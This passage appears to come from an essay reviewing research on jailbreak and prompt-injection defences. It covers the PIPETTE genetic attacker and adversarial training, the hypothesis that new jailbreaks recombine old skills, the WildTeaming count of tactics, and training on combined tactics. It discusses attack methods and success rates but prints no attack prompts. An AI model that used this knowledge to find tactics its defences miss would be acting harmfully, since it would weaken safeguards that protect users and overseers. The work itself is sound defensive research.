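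However, the attacker was not especially strong. The genetic search comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, but here a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, using instructions that didn't mention PIPETTE. On Llama, it beat Meta-SecAlign on 12.5% of the tasks, whereas stronger versions of such a search had beaten that defence on most tasks elsewhere. It beat the undefended Llama on only 17.5%, so the low rates for that model are little evidence of how well either defence works. He and colleagues accept that a larger budget might raise the success rates. They also ran only one round of attack and training, so the training attacks can't include any that exploit weaknesses that only the hardened agent has.

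### Whether new attacks recombine old skills

The dictionary method comes from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, in which Dabas and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of skills used in earlier attacks. If so, a defense that covers those skills also covers much of the tail, including attacks nobody has written yet.

The hypothesis could explain why there are so many rare attacks. Suppose that three skills each appear in a tenth of all attacks, independently of one another. All three appear together in one attack in 1,000. A defender with a log of 500 attacks will have seen each skill about 50 times, but has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never having seen all three together. A dictionary of 32 components allows 5,488 sets of one, two or three, so thousands of apparently distinct attacks could come from a few dozen skills.

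Dabas and colleagues tested this on attacks from 32 papers published over two years. They built dictionaries of skills from the earlier attacks and had language models judge how well these explained the later ones. The explanations were good and improved as the dictionaries covered more skills. The researchers also report that training a model on varied combinations of skills made it more resistant to unseen attacks, and that covering more skills mattered more than adding data.

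The PIPETTE paper reports a similar test for prompt injection. It measured how well each attacker's collection explained a published set of injections that imitate chat formatting, which none of the attackers had trained on. On Qwen3-4B, the dictionary from RL-Hammer's attacks levelled off at a score of about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. On Llama, the scores were 0.35 and 0.77. Wider coverage went with better explanations, as the hypothesis predicts, but the unseen attacks were still not fully explained. A language model gave the scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgement.

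Such scores could also make the hypothesis too easy to confirm. A dictionary with a component as broad as "misleads the model" could explain every attack. Using published attacks also favours the hypothesis, since researchers build on one another's papers. Jailbreaks that people keep secret may have less in common with published ones.

A fair test would freeze the dictionary on a certain date, then collect successful attacks written later by people who had not seen it. Human graders would score how well the dictionary explained each attack, without knowing whether the attack was a later one or came from the original data. The results would count against the hypothesis if many of the later attacks scored low and adding more old skills to the dictionary stopped helping.

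Even if a dictionary of known skills explained later attacks well, the defence might still fail. Knowing the parts of an attack helps only if a model trained on those parts also resists them in new arrangements. In Go, nearly all the successful later attackers reused the ring, so a dictionary would have explained them well, but KataGo kept losing to new versions of it. The claim that this training helps would be refuted if new combinations of skills beat a model trained on every known skill, in many combinations, as often as they beat an untrained model.

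### How many tactics there seem to be

*WildTeaming at Scale* gives the best-known count of jailbreak tactics. It used 16,854 harmful prompts from two large collections of real chats, keeping only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a lightly safeguarded model. The researchers identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 prompts, then had GPT-4 label the rest and propose new tactics. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of a tactic, about six per prompt, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters.

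| Source | Prompts | Uses of a tactic | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 43,220 | 2,526 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 62,218 | 3,903 |
| Both together | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 |

The two sources had about 741 clusters in common (2,526 + 3,903 − 5,688), which implies a total of about 13,300 by the capture-recapture method. The researchers had seen fewer than half of these. New tactics were still turning up, since adding the LMSYS chats to the WildChat ones produced 1,785 more clusters. The estimate of 13,300 is rough, because the researchers may have grouped the tactics slightly differently for each source. The true number is smaller if GPT-4 gave one tactic several names that the grouping failed to merge, and probably larger if some tactics are much more popular than others. A Good-Turing estimate would need the number of clusters that appeared only once.

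The count also depends on how finely someone divides the tactics. Dziemian and colleagues reduced nearly 1,000 clusters of prompt injections to 27 strategies, and Tava sorted jailbreaks into seven families. PIPETTE used 32 components, a setting the researchers chose after also trying 16 and 64, so that number does not measure how many skills exist. None of these counts shows how many strategies a defender must cover, because that depends on how far training against one tactic protects against similar ones.

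*WildTeaming* trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 50,000 artificial jailbreaks, each combining two to seven of the paper's tactics chosen at random, along with harmless prompts and plain harmful requests. New jailbreaks made in the same way succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with 71.0% against a model with no safety training. For a separate set of jailbreaks that people had shared online, the rates were 14.0% and 66.0%. The shared jailbreaks succeeded 27.3% of the time against a model trained on existing public safety data, even though that data included jailbreaks of the same kind.

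Training on varied combinations therefore also helped protect the model against jailbreaks from another source, though less completely than against more attacks like those in training. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test the model against someone looking for a tactic outside the 5,688.
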